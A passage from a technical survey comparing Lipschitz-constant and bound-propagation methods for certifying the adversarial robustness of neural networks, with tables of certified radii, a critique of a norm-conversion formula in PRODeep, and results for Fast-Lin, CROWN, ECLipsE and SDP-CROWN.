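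However, six radii from two networks are weak evidence. The symbolic radii for the deeper network are given to only one significant digit, so the ratio for its second input could be anywhere between 2.1 and 2.9 from rounding alone. The comparison also lacks the robust radii, so it does not show how far below them each method's radii fall.

Neither method is the strongest in its family. Fast-Lin and CROWN usually prove larger radii than symbolic propagation, and a separate L-infinity constant for each margin could prove larger ones than the converted Euclidean constant. The ratios in the table are therefore specific to these two methods and would change with a stronger method from either family.

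### An error in the conversion to L-infinity

The Lipschitz radii may also be too large. For a network with $n$ inputs, $m$ classes, a Euclidean constant $L$ and a smallest margin $g$, Yang and colleagues state the L-infinity radius as

$$r = \frac{\sqrt m}{2\sqrt n\,L}\;g ,$$

whereas the geometry of the scores gives $g/(\sqrt{2n}\,L)$, as derived earlier. The first expression is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{m/2}$. The two agree for two classes. For ten classes, the first is 2.24 times too large, and for a thousand classes it would be 22 times too large.

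The error comes from an inequality between norms. For a vector $v$ of $m$ score changes, the paper uses

$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le m^{1/p - 1/2}\,\lVert v\rVert_2 .$$

This is correct for $p$ up to 2 but fails for larger $p$. For L-infinity, it would mean that no single score can move by more than the Euclidean length of the whole change divided by $\sqrt m$. If one of ten scores moves by 1 and the others don't move, that limit is 0.32. The inequality holds only when all ten scores move by the same amount, but an attacker needs to move only two, those of the winning class and its rival.

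A network with a single input $x$ shows the consequence. Let its first two scores be $x/\sqrt 2$ and $-x/\sqrt 2$, and let eight further classes have the constant score −10. The score vector moves by exactly one unit of Euclidean length per unit of $x$, so $L = 1$. At $x = 1$ the margin is $\sqrt 2$, and the decision changes at $x = 0$, so the robust radius is 1. The correct formula gives exactly 1. The formula in the paper gives

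$$\frac{\sqrt{10}}{2}\cdot\sqrt 2 = 2.24 ,$$

which would certify the point $x = -1$, where the second class wins. The eight extra classes never compete for the decision, yet adding more of them would enlarge the supposed safe radius without limit.

For L1 changes, the same inequality is wrong on the input side, and the formula gives a radius $\sqrt{2n/m}$ times as large as the constant can guarantee, or 12.5 times on MNIST. Only the Euclidean case, which needs neither norm conversion, is right for any number of classes.

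The paper's worked example has two classes, so it could not have exposed the problem, but it contains two errors of its own. The network computes $\tanh(x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$ and $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (1, 0) the scores are −0.762 and 0.762, but the paper prints −1.238 for the first, which raises the margin from 1.52 to 2.00 and the Euclidean radius from 0.468 to 0.613. The paper then gives this Euclidean radius as an L-infinity radius. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.613 is safe, because the decision changes only where $x_2$ reaches 2/3, but the Lipschitz constant of 2.303 does not prove it. With the correct margin and conversion, the Lipschitz method proves an L-infinity radius of 0.331, and interval bounds prove 0.4.

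### What the correction would do to the table

The formula appears in the submitted version of the article that Yang and colleagues published in *Formal Aspects of Computing*. That version does not say which expression the program behind the radius table used. If it used the printed formula, every Lipschitz radius in the table has to shrink by a factor of 2.24:

| Network | Input | Lipschitz radius if corrected | Symbolic radius | Ratio |
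|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 1 | 0.0089 | 0.037 | 4.1 |
| | 2 | 0.0072 | 0.018 | 2.5 |
| | 3 | 0.0080 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 9 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.007 | 6.5 |
| | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 5.6 |
| | 3 | 0.0011 | 0.008 | 7.5 |

The ratios would then range from about 2.5 to 7.5 instead of 1.1 to 3.3. If the program used a correct conversion, the original figures are unchanged.

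The networks' scores could show which formula produced the Lipschitz radii. For a given radius and Lipschitz constant, each formula implies a different margin. The six margins would lie between 6.8 and 10.2 with the printed formula, and between 15 and 23 with the correct one. Yang and colleagues released their MNIST networks, so anyone can compute typical margins and see which range fits.

Even if the radii are too large as Lipschitz certificates, they are still safe, because each is smaller than the radius that symbolic propagation proved for the same input. The error would only have made the Lipschitz method look better than it is. But the paper also uses Lipschitz radii to filter a batch of 10,000 images, and there a radius that is too large could let an unsafe region pass without a second check.

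Yang and colleagues used LipSDP-Neuron, which is sound, for the deeper network, but they do not name the mode they used for the smaller one. If it was LipSDP-Network, the constant of 23.928 and the three radii have no valid proof.

### Constants too large to use

Yang and colleagues also computed Lipschitz constants for larger MNIST networks but did not convert them to radii. The last column below gives the radii under the correct conversion, assuming a generous margin of 10.

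| Hidden layers | LipSDP mode | Time | Constant | Radius for a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 200 neurons | Neuron | 608 s | 241 | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 7 of 1,000 neurons | Layer | 7.4 s | $4.6 \times 10^{8}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 14 of 500 neurons | Layer | 6.2 s | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 14 of 500 neurons, split in two | Neuron | 262 s | $5.0 \times 10^{12}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-14}$ |

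The radii in the last three rows are too small to be of practical use. One brightness step in an ordinary greyscale image is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the network with seven hidden layers would need a margin of about 70 million to certify a change of that size. Its radius of $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$ is about a hundredth of the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, so the certified range around a nearly white pixel contains no other single-precision value.

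Yang and colleagues present these results as evidence that semidefinite programming works efficiently on large networks. The programs do finish quickly, in seconds for the Layer mode, but that speed is of little use if the resulting certificate covers only the image itself.

Depth alone does not explain the size of the constants. The constant for the network with nine hidden layers is almost two million times smaller than the constant for the network with seven. The two networks also differ in width, trained weights and LipSDP mode, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. It also does not include lower bounds, so the true constants could be far smaller. On the deepest network, the Neuron mode with a split reduced the constant by a factor of 4.9, but a useful radius would require a reduction by a factor of many billions.

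The paper lists a much more promising constant of 707.5 for a convolutional network with 12,412 neurons, but this is not a proven bound. It is the product of three constants for parts of the network, and two of them come from the invalid Network mode.

### Radii beside the exact answer

Weng and colleagues used more images than the PRODeep comparison and included the exact robust radius on two small networks, which that comparison lacks. They averaged over 100 MNIST test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the largest radius within which the network could not switch to a given target class, using the runner-up, a random class and the least likely class as targets. The region methods used a binary search of at most 15 steps, and Reluplex computed the exact radius.

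The table shows average L-infinity radii. Fast-Lip is a Lipschitz method, but it bounds the margin's slope only inside the region under test.

| Network and target | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Exact (Reluplex) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20, runner-up | 0.0167 | 0.0191 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 2 layers of 20, random | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2 layers of 20, least likely | 0.0398 | 0.0448 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
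| 3 layers of 20, runner-up | 0.0094 | 0.0158 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
| 3 layers of 20, random | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3 layers of 20, least likely | 0.0196 | 0.0304 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

The average radius Fast-Lin proves is between 29 and 46 percent of the exact average. Weng and colleagues describe the gap as a factor of two to three, which fits every row except the last, where it is 3.4. Fast-Lip's radius is close to Fast-Lin's on the shallower network and about 60 percent of it on the deeper one. So even on networks this small, both fast methods usually prove less than half of the robust radius. The attack overshoots the exact distance by only 4 to 19 percent.

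The runner-up rows matter most for the robust radius because the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision usually changes it to the runner-up class. Averages for less likely targets are larger because reaching them takes a larger perturbation.

Better linear bounds close little of the gap to the exact radius. Weng and colleagues also solved a linear program for every neuron, which gives the best bounds possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately with straight lines. For the random target, this raised the average radius from 0.0309 to 0.0319 on the shallower network and from 0.0229 to 0.0246 on the deeper one. Computing the exact radius takes far longer. On the three-layer network, Reluplex needed between 4.7 and 12.6 hours per image on average, while Fast-Lin needed about six milliseconds.

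### Norm products, and a better use of the same numbers

The small-network tests did not include a global Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues included one, the product of the layers' norms, in tests on networks with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per layer. Reluplex was too slow for these networks, so only attacks give an upper limit on the safe radius.

They reported the radii from these products for both L-infinity and Euclidean changes. The fourth column shows a second valid L-infinity radius, found by dividing the Euclidean average by $\sqrt n$, which is 28 for MNIST and 55.4 for CIFAR-10. All values are averages for random target classes.

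| Network | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Converted Euclidean norm product | L-infinity norm product | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0251 | 0.0144 | 0.0026 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0124 | 0.0037 | 0.00007 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0026 | 0.0063 | 0.00001 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | below 0.00001 | 0.024 |
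| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.00007 | 0.00019 | below 0.00001 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.00008 | 0.000005 | below 0.00001 | 0.022 |

On the three MNIST networks, Fast-Lin's radii are 12, about 300 and about 800 times those from the L-infinity products, but only 2.1, 6.1 and 1.3 times those from the converted products. Most of the apparent gap on these networks therefore comes from the choice of layer norm.

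The Euclidean product does better because it loses a factor to the change of norm only once, when the final bound is converted. On MNIST that factor is 28. A product of L-infinity norms can incur a similar loss at every layer, because a layer's L-infinity norm can be up to √n times its Euclidean norm, where n is the number of values entering the layer. For 1,024 neurons, √n is 32.

The converted product proves a larger radius than Fast-Lip on the four-layer MNIST network and the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, although Fast-Lip analyses each region separately and the product is one fixed number per network. Fast-Lin proves a larger radius than the product in every row, by factors of 28, 4.6 and 256 on the CIFAR-10 networks. The order between the two families therefore holds, but the size of the lead varies greatly between networks and does not grow steadily with depth.

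The two sets of tests may have used different random targets, but this doubt doesn't apply to the runner-up and least likely classes. On the four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's radius is 1.8 times the converted product's for the runner-up and only 1.06 times for the least likely class.

The robust radius could lie anywhere between Fast-Lin's radius and the distance in the attack column. That distance is 4.2 times Fast-Lin's radius on the two-layer network and 21 times on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. If attacks were as accurate here as on the small networks, Fast-Lin would prove about a quarter of the robust radius in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

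Training can change the radii more than the choice between the two fast methods. Weng and colleagues retrained the three-layer MNIST network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. For random targets, the average radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173 with Fast-Lin and from 0.012 to 0.116 with Fast-Lip, which narrowed the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.5. Test accuracy fell from 98.5 to 97.3 percent. On the four-layer network, Fast-Lin's radius rose almost fourteenfold, from 0.008 to 0.112. The paper gives no norm products for the retrained networks, so it is unclear whether the radius from a global constant would have grown as much.

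### A benchmark at one fixed radius

Li and colleagues tested a much wider range of methods on CIFAR-10. They trained seven architectures, ranging from 50 to about 200,000 neurons, once with adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but does not aim at provable bounds, and once with CROWN-IBP, which uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. They tested every method on the same 100 images for each of the 14 networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per image.

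Their paper reports certified accuracy: the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves safe at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. These are the percentages for two of the architectures:

| Method | Smallest network, adversarial | Smallest network, CROWN-IBP | Smallest convolutional network, adversarial | Smallest convolutional network, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
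| Norm product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-Lip | 12 | 27 | 0 | 24 |
| Intervals | 0 | 27 | 0 | 34 |
| CROWN | 15 | 27 | 8 | 33 |
| Branch-and-bound | 19 | 27 | 8 | 34 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 22 | 28 | 34 | 34 |

The norm product certified no images on any of the 14 networks. CROWN certified at least one image on nine of them and Fast-Lip on five. This agrees with the radii Weng and colleagues measured, but the percentage of images certified at one radius is less informative than the radii themselves. A method that proves 0.030 for every image and a method that proves 0.00001 both score zero at 0.031, so we can't tell from the zeros whether the norm product missed narrowly or by a factor of a thousand.

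A zero can also mean that a method was too slow, because Li and colleagues count an unfinished proof as a failure. CROWN's score of 0 on the largest network could have either cause. Slowness is unlikely to explain a zero for the norm product, which needs only one norm per layer. The small sample also limits the finer comparisons. Fast-Lip's 12 percent and CROWN's 15 percent on the smallest network differ by three images out of 100.

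Li and colleagues also rank the families from loosest to tightest: Lipschitz bounds, intervals, zonotopes, and the linear bounds of Fast-Lin and CROWN. They base the two lowest steps of this ranking on their benchmark, but the results do not support it for every network. Intervals certified nothing on any of the seven adversarially trained networks, while Fast-Lip certified 12 percent on the smallest. In the order proven in the previous section, intervals rank above only the L-infinity norm product, and a local Lipschitz bound such as Fast-Lip can be tighter or looser than intervals.

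The training method also strongly affects how the region methods rank against each other. On the third convolutional network after CROWN-IBP training, intervals certified 38 percent of the images, close to the upper limit of 40 percent, while Fast-Lin certified 7 percent and CROWN none. On the smallest network with the same training, Fast-Lip, intervals, CROWN and branch-and-bound all certified 27 percent. A comparison limited to networks trained this way would suggest that the choice of method hardly matters, or that intervals, the crudest region method, are the best.

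### What a decisive comparison would need

None of the three sets of measurements compares the radii proved by the strongest methods of each family. Yang and colleagues used a good Euclidean constant, but only for the whole score vector and with six radii. Weng and colleagues measured radii on hundreds of network-image pairs, but their only global constant was the norm product. Li and colleagues tested many methods, but at a single radius. More recent evaluations measure other things. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares constants on random networks, and the verification competitions count queries solved within a time limit.

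A fairer test would use a separate Lipschitz constant for every pair of classes. It would compute each constant in two ways, directly for L-infinity with a method such as GeoLIP and by converting a sound Euclidean bound, then keep the larger radius at each image. This is feasible on medium-sized networks. LipSDP-Neuron took 608 seconds on the network with nine hidden layers, so at that rate the 45 constants for ten classes would take about 7.6 hours. They could then be reused for any number of images with almost no further computation.

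The region-based methods tested should include intervals, CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimised slopes, all with the same search tolerance, which should be small compared with the radii. A complete verifier should bracket the robust radius wherever it finishes, and an attack should provide the upper limit elsewhere. The networks should include ordinary, adversarially trained and verifiably trained ones, because the benchmark shows how much the ranking of methods depends on training.

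The results should list a radius for every image and method as well as averages. Suppose one method proves radii of 0.100 and 0.001 on two images and another proves 0.050 and 0.002. The first has almost twice the average, but the second proves a larger radius on one of the two images. With individual radii, readers could count how often a Lipschitz certificate proves the larger radius, which they can't do from the averages above, and calculate the share of images certified at any radius.

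On the four-layer MNIST network of Weng and colleagues, the Euclidean norm product, converted to L-infinity, proves an average radius of 0.0063, against 0.0082 for Fast-Lin and 0.0100 for CROWN. ECLipsE's Lipschitz bound was a third below the norm product on the MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues tested. An equal improvement on Weng's network would raise the Lipschitz radius to about 0.0095, above Fast-Lin and just short of CROWN.

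## Whether a local Lipschitz constant closes the gap

A local Lipschitz constant only has to hold in a ball around the input, so steep slopes outside the ball don't affect it. In the three-neuron network above, the margin at the origin is 1, and replacing the global constant of 5 with a local constant of 2 raises the certified radius from 0.2 to the full 0.5.

### A certificate cannot reach beyond its ball

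Suppose $L_R$ bounds the margin's change per unit of L-infinity change, but only between points within distance $R$ of $x_0$. The margin then stays above $g(x_0) - L_R\,\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ up to $R$. The constant says nothing about points farther away, so the safe radius is

$$r = \min\left(R,\ \frac{g(x_0)}{L_R}\right).$$

A small ball usually has a small constant, but the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's own radius. A large ball may include steeper slopes, which raise the constant. In the three-neuron network, the exact $L_R$ is 2 for every $R$ up to 2 and 5 for larger $R$, where $h_3$ switches on. A ball of radius 0.3 therefore certifies a radius of 0.3, any ball with a radius from 0.5 to 2 certifies 0.5, and a ball of radius 3 certifies only 0.2.

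The user has to search for a good $R$, much as a region-by-region verifier searches for the largest provable box. Choosing too large an $R$ is somewhat less of a problem here, because $g(x_0)/L_R$ is still a valid radius when it is smaller than $R$, whereas a failed proof with linear bounds gives no radius.

However, a local constant is much less reusable than a global one. For another input $x'$ inside the ball, it still proves a safe radius equal to the smaller of $g(x')/L_R$ and the distance from $x'$ to the ball's edge. But a different image normally lies far outside the ball and needs its own computation.

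### Bounding the slope inside a ball

Fast-Lip, the local Lipschitz method of Weng and colleagues, begins with the neuron ranges that Fast-Lin computes over the ball. A neuron that is on throughout the ball has slope 1, and one that is off has slope 0. An unstable neuron may have either slope. In a network with one hidden layer, let $c_{ik}$ be the weight from input $k$ to neuron $i$ times the neuron's weight in the margin. The margin's slope in input $k$ then satisfies

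$$\sum_{i\ \text{on}} c_{ik} + \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} \min(0, c_{ik}) \;\le\; \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k} \;\le\; \sum_{i\ \text{on}} c_{ik} + \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} \max(0, c_{ik}).$$

Fast-Lip takes the larger absolute value of the two limits for each input and adds these values to get a valid $L_R$ for L-infinity changes.

Adding up the largest absolute slope in each coordinate can overstate the local Lipschitz constant. For example, the margin $2 + h_1 - h_2$ has a robust radius of 1 at the origin. Once $R$ exceeds 0.5, both neurons are unstable, so the slope in $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 and the slope in $x_2$ between 0 and 2. Fast-Lip therefore computes a constant of 3 and certifies a radius of 0.67. The true local constant is 2, because a slope of 1 or −1 in $x_1$ requires exactly one neuron to be on, while a slope of 2 in $x_2$ requires both.

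In deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the calculation layer by layer, multiplying ranges of slopes by the next weight matrix. Weng and colleagues recommend starting at the output, because a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, so the intermediate matrices stay smaller.

The ranges can widen at every layer. RecurJac (2019) limits this by using the signs of partial products of slopes and weights. If a partial product is known to be positive or known to be negative, the worst slope for the neuron it multiplies is also known. RecurJac can then combine that slope with the next weights before it takes ranges, so that terms can cancel, much as in symbolic propagation.

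Shi and colleagues applied linear bound propagation to the gradient itself in 2022. In the chain rule, an unstable neuron multiplies some quantity $y$ by a slope $s$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\frac{l}{u-l}\,(u - y) \;\le\; s\,y \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l).$$

The upper line is the one that Fast-Lin and CROWN place above an unstable ReLU, and the lower line is its mirror image. The verifier can substitute these lines through the layers as it does when bounding outputs.

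For networks with differentiable activation functions, *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses intervals to enclose the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each input, over any box of inputs. The largest norm of any matrix in the enclosure is a certified local Lipschitz constant for that box.

### Exact local constants

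*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes exact computation of a local Lipschitz constant as NP-complete, so restricting the region does not remove the worst-case difficulty, though it can make small cases manageable.

LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. One group of constraints links these states to inputs in the region, and another encodes the chain rule. The program needs numerical bounds on its quantities, so LipMIP first propagates bounds through the network, as a region verifier does.

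The slope that software computes at a ReLU's kink can be wrong. The function $2x - \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The software library PyTorch assigns a ReLU the slope 0 at zero and therefore computes a slope of 2 at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis rule out such cases by requiring a network's neurons to be in general position, which excludes coincidences in where they switch. Almost every choice of weights and biases meets this condition.

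LipBaB (2021) computes the exact local Lipschitz constant by branch-and-bound. In the example with margin $2 + h_1 - h_2$ and $R = 1$, the initial bound is 3. Splitting on $h_1$ lowers the bound to 2 where $h_1$ is off but leaves it at 3 where $h_1$ is on. Splitting the second region on $h_2$ lowers the bound to 2 in both parts. The local constant is therefore 2, which proves the full radius of 1.

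A zonotope gives the same constant without splitting. It represents the two neurons' slopes as $(1 + e_1)/2$ and $(1 + e_2)/2$, with $e_1$ and $e_2$ between −1 and 1, so the margin's slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are expressed in the same variables. The largest sum of the absolute values of these two margin slopes is 2. With many unstable neurons, however, finding that maximum exactly is hard.

*ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact Lipschitz constants for piecewise linear networks, including some that use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts groups of values. For one small network trained on bike-sharing data, the global constant was 4.23 and took 6 minutes to compute. In a box extending 0.1 from the origin in each coordinate, the constant was 3.32 and took 5.1 seconds. In one test, LipSDP's Network mode returned a value below the exact constant, which is further evidence that this mode is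 unsound.

Even an exact local constant need not give the exact robust radius, although *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* treats the second as following from the first. Take the margin

$$g(x) = 1 - 3\max(0, x - 2)$$

at $x = 0$. It reaches zero at $x = 2.33$. The exact local constant is 0 for $R$ up to 2 and 3 for any larger ball, so the best local certificate is 2. Interval arithmetic proves the full 2.33, because it subtracts only what the neuron can actually contribute by the edge of the box.

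### Regional constants in PRODeep

Yang and colleagues combine the two families in PRODeep. Symbolic propagation bounds the inputs to the activation functions over a region. These bounds narrow the range of slopes the functions can have there, and LipSDP uses the narrower range to compute a Lipschitz constant for that region.

They illustrate this with the same two-class network as before, with outputs $\tanh(x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$ and $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ and a global constant of 2.303. In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), they report a constant of 1.122, about half the global one. With their printed margin of 2.00, the division gives 1.26, but the constant holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is 0.1. The global constant gave a larger certified radius, 0.613, with the same margin.

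The paper has "max" in this calculation where its corollary requires "min", but the result it gives, 0.1, is the minimum. The maximum would give a certified radius of 1.26, which is too large because the decision changes at a distance of 0.667.

The regional constant is also too small, because Yang and colleagues let both tanh inputs vary by only 0.1. Changes of up to 0.1 in $x_1$ and $x_2$ can move the first tanh input by up to 0.3 and the second by up to 0.2. Using the correct ranges raises the constant to about 1.45, but the limit of 0.1 still determines the result.

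A larger ball barely helps in this example. With the correct margin, recomputing the slope limits for Euclidean balls and choosing the best $R$ raises the Euclidean radius from 0.468 with the global constant to 0.471. Within that distance, the first tanh can reach its steepest slope, so the local constant is almost as large as the global one.

Yang and colleagues tested six trained MNIST networks and found that local Lipschitz constants were at most 0.9 percent smaller than global ones. For a tanh network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, the global Euclidean constant was 37.428 and took 24 seconds to compute. The local constants for balls of radius 0.001 around three inputs were between 37.32 and 37.41, and each took 111 to 125 seconds.

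Those local constants can certify a radius of at most 0.001. The global constant of 37.428, correctly converted to L-infinity, certifies a larger radius at any input with a margin above 1.48.

The reductions are probably small because the formula that Yang and colleagues present uses one lower and one upper slope limit for the whole network. If one tanh neuron has an input near zero, its slope is near 1, which keeps the upper limit high for every other neuron.

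### Separate slope limits for each neuron

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* removes this restriction. At each layer, it bounds how fast each neuron's input can change as the network's input changes. It multiplies that bound by the ball's radius to get the neuron's input range, which determines that neuron's own slope limits. It then uses these limits to bound the next layer. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear, and the method merges it with the next one.

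All its constants use the Euclidean norm. The table shows results for a random network with 5 inputs and 30 layers of 128 neurons. The activation function is leaky ReLU, with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. Acc is the most accurate variant, Fast uses one optimisation weight per layer, and CF replaces the optimisation with a formula.

| Radius of the ball | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
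| 5 | 1,800,000 | 2,200,000 | 20,600,000 |
| 1/5 | 84,700 | 660,000 | 12,000,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 67,500 | 6,010,000 |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2,670,000 |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 601,000 |

The product of layer norms is about 31 billion. No valid local constant can be smaller than the norm of the gradient at the centre, which is 0.0015. Acc and Fast give constants close to this in the smallest ball, so they are essentially exact there. Acc's constant falls by a factor of about 9 million between radii of 1/5 and 1/25, so the choice of $R$ is critical. The constant does not always fall as the radius shrinks, and Acc's was slightly larger at 1/625 than at 1/125.

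The gain was much smaller on an MNIST network with three hidden layers, trained to have small slopes. The researchers tried eight radii from 1/2 to 1/256 at each of 20 inputs, using the Fast variant. At the first input, the margin was about 0.97:

| $R$ | Local constant | Margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L_R$ | Certified Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 47.5 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 1/64 | 34.9 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
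| 1/128 | 14.3 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |

The best of these balls has radius 1/64, and that radius limits the certificate. The same happened at eight of the 20 inputs, where trying more radii could have given a larger certificate.

The average certified radius was 0.0122, which the paper reports as 6.14 times the radius from the product of layer norms. Most of that gain was already present at $R = 1/2$, where the method's constant was 59.96 at all 20 inputs, against a norm product of 236.4. Using 59.96 throughout would give an average radius of 0.0078, so the smaller balls add a factor of only 1.56. Converted to L-infinity, the average of 0.0122 becomes 0.00044, about a ninth of one brightness step.

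### Bounds on the gradient against bounds on the output

Local Lipschitz methods are largely abstract interpretation applied to the gradient. They compute the same neuron ranges as the region methods, then propagate a set of possible slopes backwards through the network. If every ReLU is stable throughout the ball, the gradient is constant there, so Fast-Lip is exact, like symbolic propagation. The two methods differ only when some neurons are unstable.

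For L-infinity changes and one hidden layer, Fast-Lin never proves a smaller radius than Fast-Lip. To see why, consider an unstable neuron whose range has midpoint $m$ and half-width $a$. Fast-Lin's line has slope $(1+t)/2$, where $t = m/a$. Replacing the ReLU with this line lowers the bound at the centre by at most $R\lvert c_{ik}\rvert(1 - \lvert t\rvert)/2$ for each input $k$.

Now move input $k$ by $R$ in the direction that lowers Fast-Lin's bound. If this also lowers the neuron's contribution, the total loss is at most

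$$R\,\lvert c_{ik}\rvert\left(\frac{1+t}{2} + \frac{1-\lvert t\rvert}{2}\right) \le R\,\lvert c_{ik}\rvert .$$

If the move raises the contribution, the gain at least cancels the loss at the centre. For a move in the same direction, Fast-Lip subtracts the full $R\lvert c_{ik}\rvert$ when the contribution falls and adds nothing when it rises. Summing over the neurons and inputs shows that Fast-Lin's bound is at least as high as Fast-Lip's.

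An exact local constant can still beat Fast-Lin, as these L-infinity radii at the origin show:

| Margin | Robust radius | Exact global constant | Fast-Lip | Exact local constant | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + h_1 - h_2 - 3h_3$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2 + h_1 - h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $1 - 3\max(0, x-2)$ | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

The proof above does not extend to L1 changes, where Fast-Lip can do much better. For the margin $1 - \sum_i \max(0, x_i)$ with all $n$ inputs at zero, Fast-Lip uses only the largest single slope, which is 1, and proves the full L1 radius of 1. Fast-Lin proves only $2/(n+1)$ because it counts the gap above every neuron at once, although an L1 change cannot raise all the inputs by the full radius. This may help explain why Weng and colleagues measured an average L1 radius of 5.10 for Fast-Lip and 3.88 for Fast-Lin on their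 two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer.

Their tests also suggest what L-infinity radii tighter local constants could prove for trained networks. CLEVER estimates the local constant from sampled gradients, so its radii are not certificates. On the two small MNIST networks with exact results, its average radii for random targets were 0.0428 and 0.0385, well above Fast-Lin's but only about 55 percent of the exact averages. On the four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CLEVER's average was 30 times Fast-Lip's. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the shortfall in Fast-Lip's radii on that network comes from its loose bound on the gradient. Proving a nearly exact constant could require the case splits used by LipMIP or LipBaB, but a complete verifier can use similar splits to bound the margin directly and find the exact robust radius.

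## When the order narrows or reverses: Euclidean perturbations and networks trained for small constants

The comparisons so far mostly used L-infinity balls and networks trained without controlling the Lipschitz constant. The order can reverse for Euclidean perturbations on networks trained to have small layer norms. There, the product of those norms can certify many times as many images as the leading bound propagation tools.

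### What a round ball costs bound propagation

Take a network with 784 inputs, all of them zero, and the margin

$$g(x) = 28 - \sum_{i=1}^{784} \max(0, x_i).$$

The worst perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ raises every input by $r/28$ and lowers the margin by $28r$, so the robust Euclidean radius is exactly 1. The layers have norms 1 and 28, and multiplying them gives a Lipschitz bound of 28, which is tight enough to prove the full radius.

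Bound propagation needs a range for each neuron. A Euclidean ball of radius $r$ lets any single input change by $r$, so each range runs from $-r$ to $r$ and the upper line is $(x_i + r)/2$. Adding up the lines gives

$$g(x) \ge 28 - \tfrac12 \sum_i x_i - 392\,r \ge 28 - 14r - 392r ,$$

which proves a radius of only 0.069. The term $14r$ is correct for the round ball. The loss comes from the $392r$, which adds up 784 constants as if every input could change by the full $r$ at once. That happens only at a corner of the enclosing box, 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Optimising the lower slopes, as α-CROWN does, changes nothing here because the bound uses only the upper lines. For L-infinity changes, in contrast, bound propagation and the norm product both prove the full robust radius of 1/28.

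*SDP-CROWN* keeps the lines but recalculates the constant for the ball. Let a layer's ReLUs receive values from a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero, let $c$ hold their coefficients in the margin and $g$ the slopes of the resulting linear bound. The two constants are then

$$-\rho\,\lVert \min(g, 0)\rVert_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\rho\,\lVert \min(c - g,\, g,\, 0)\rVert_2 .$$

Bound propagation uses the first, and SDP-CROWN uses the second. In the example, every slope is −1/2, so the constant shrinks from $392r$ to $14r$ and SDP-CROWN proves the exact radius of 1. A ball centred elsewhere needs one extra parameter per layer, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent. Any positive value of this parameter gives a sound bound.

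SDP-CROWN also needs a ball that contains the values entering each later layer. It can compute the ball's radius by multiplying the input radius by the norms of the preceding layers. It is therefore a hybrid, a region method that uses a Lipschitz bound.

### Euclidean results on the same networks

*SDP-CROWN* compares the methods on nine networks retrained to have small layer norms. The largest, ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, these were the certified accuracies on 200 test images:

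| Method | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s per image |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s per image |
| BICCOS (β-CROWN with cutting planes) | 6.0% | 282 s per image |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s per image |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% | |

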